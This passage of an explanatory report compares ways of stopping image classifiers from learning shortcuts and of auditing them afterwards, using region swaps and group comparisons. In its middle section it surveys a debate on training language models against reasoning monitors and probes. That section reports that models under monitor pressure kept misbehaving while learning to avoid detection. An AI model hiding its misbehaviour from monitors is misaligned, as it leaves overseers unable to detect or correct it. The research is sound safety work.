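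The results for the input-gradient penalty are weak evidence about the method itself. On both tasks with a shortcut, the search selected a penalty weight of 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, which nearly disabled the penalty. Even the highest value allowed, 10, was far below the 1,000 that Ross and colleagues usually used.

Viviano and colleagues also used a validation set with the same shortcut as the training set and fixed every penalty weight at 1. On the heart images, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.96 in validation but 0.64 in testing. Masked training, which has no weight to set, had the highest test AUC on both tasks, 0.78 and 0.43, although 0.43 is worse than random guessing.

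These results weaken both sides of the argument. GradMask's pneumonia maps support the warning that a penalty can improve the attribution without producing a useful classifier. But masked training, which changes only the data, also produced misleading maps. They looked no better than those from ordinary training on the synthetic task, and were worse by two of three measures on pneumonia. If maps are this unreliable even when training does not optimize them, keeping them out of training does little to preserve their usefulness for auditing.

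The location of the shortcut may explain part of the mismatch. The hospital or the direction of the X-ray affects the whole image, including the part that experts marked as relevant. A network can therefore use the shortcut entirely inside the relevant region and still have a good map. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that they used small datasets and large differences between training and test data. Their results are less worrying for a colored patch, which has a clear outline.

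### The debate over training on interpretability measures

A similar dispute arose over language models in 2025 and 2026. Researchers monitor these models by reading the reasoning they write before answering and by using probes, small classifiers that detect concepts in a model's internal activations. If training rewards a model for satisfying such a monitor, the monitor may stop being a useful check.

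In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the blogger Zvi argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools used to analyze that process. He cited an OpenAI study in which models under strong pressure from a monitor kept misbehaving but learned to avoid detection. He also warned that developers indirectly select for models that a monitor doesn't catch, even if they only use its findings to fix the training setup.

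*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post from February 2026, objects that all training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want. Whether training on a model's internals is worse than training on its behavior is an empirical question. The post also argues that training takes the easiest path, so a safeguard only has to be harder to evade than the intended behavior is to learn. For image classifiers, this suggests that a penalty is safer when the core feature is easy to learn. One commenter replied that developers need a detector that they don't train on, because once they train on a model's internals, good behavior may only mean that the internals have become harder to read.

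*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, but a single test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. The essay acknowledges that simply training against a probe teaches the model to evade it, and that separating the tools has limits because many interpretability tools share the same assumptions.

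*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) accepts training on a measure as long as developers keep others that are uncorrelated with it. Measures can be correlated because training makes them fail together or because they miss the same problems. The post cites a success by Prasad and colleagues (2026), who used probes to reward a model for avoiding false statements. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't increase its reward by changing its own activations. The probes still worked on the model after training.

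*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is also tentatively in favor of such training, while accepting that it partly optimizes for hidden misbehavior.

A measure's usefulness for auditing depends partly on how directly the training signal acts on it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Zvi about straightforward cases, but considers designs more promising when the signal does not directly alter the part of the system that the measure reads. In the usual forms of reinforcement learning, a probe's score affects only the size of the reward, and no derivative passes through the probe. An explanation penalty acts directly on the measure, because training differentiates the attribution itself to find the quickest way to lower it.

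In the clothing experiment, the network with the Grad-CAM penalty looked nearly clean under both gradient-based methods, whose measures are correlated, but not under LIME, which works differently. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that future work penalize several attribution methods at once to close loopholes, but a developer who does this will have fewer methods left for the audit.

Some audits can be done without inspecting the model's internals. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for auditing language models, found that questioning a model worked at least as well as every method of inspecting its internals when the model's explanations were faithful. A developer can't question an image classifier, but can change its input and see how its output changes.

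### Swapping the region and comparing groups

In a region-swap audit, the developer replaces the masked part of a test image with the same part of another image and checks whether the prediction changes. For the lesion images, this works as follows:

1. Set aside photographs of malignant lesions that played no part in training.
2. Paste a patch from a benign photograph into each one, without covering the lesion.
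3. As a control, paste ordinary skin of the same size and shape into the same place.
4. Count how many predictions change from malignant to benign in each version, and subtract the control from the result with patches.

The control, which resembles Nauta and colleagues' artificial skin, separates the effect of the patch from the effect of a visible seam or lost skin. If adding a patch changes none of 300 predictions, the true rate of changed predictions is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for similar images and patches.

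A swap tests whole patches, so it would expose the pair of ReLU units that a gradient map misses. It shows directly whether swapping the patch changes the network's answer on one image, while an attribution map is only indirect evidence of how the network behaves.

If the developer trained the network on images with swapped regions, an audit that also swaps regions is not an independent measure. The network may have learned to ignore pasted patches, with their slightly wrong edges or lighting, and still respond to the same content in unedited photographs. The audit should therefore differ from the remedy, so a swap is a good choice after an explanation penalty. After region replacement, the developer needs unedited photographs, or at least patches and pasting methods that training did not include. An attribution map can also help here, as a prompt for further tests.

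Comparing accuracy by group uses unedited photographs, so it avoids pasting artifacts. Viviano and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in their X-rays by reversing the link between disease and hospital or direction, which meant testing mostly on the groups that were rare in training. But groups can differ in more than the shortcut, as the patched and unpatched lesions may. A swap avoids this problem because it keeps the lesion the same.

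For the lesion classifier, a group comparison also requires real photographs that show a cancer beside a patch. If the network recognizes about 80 percent of these cancers, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 photographs.
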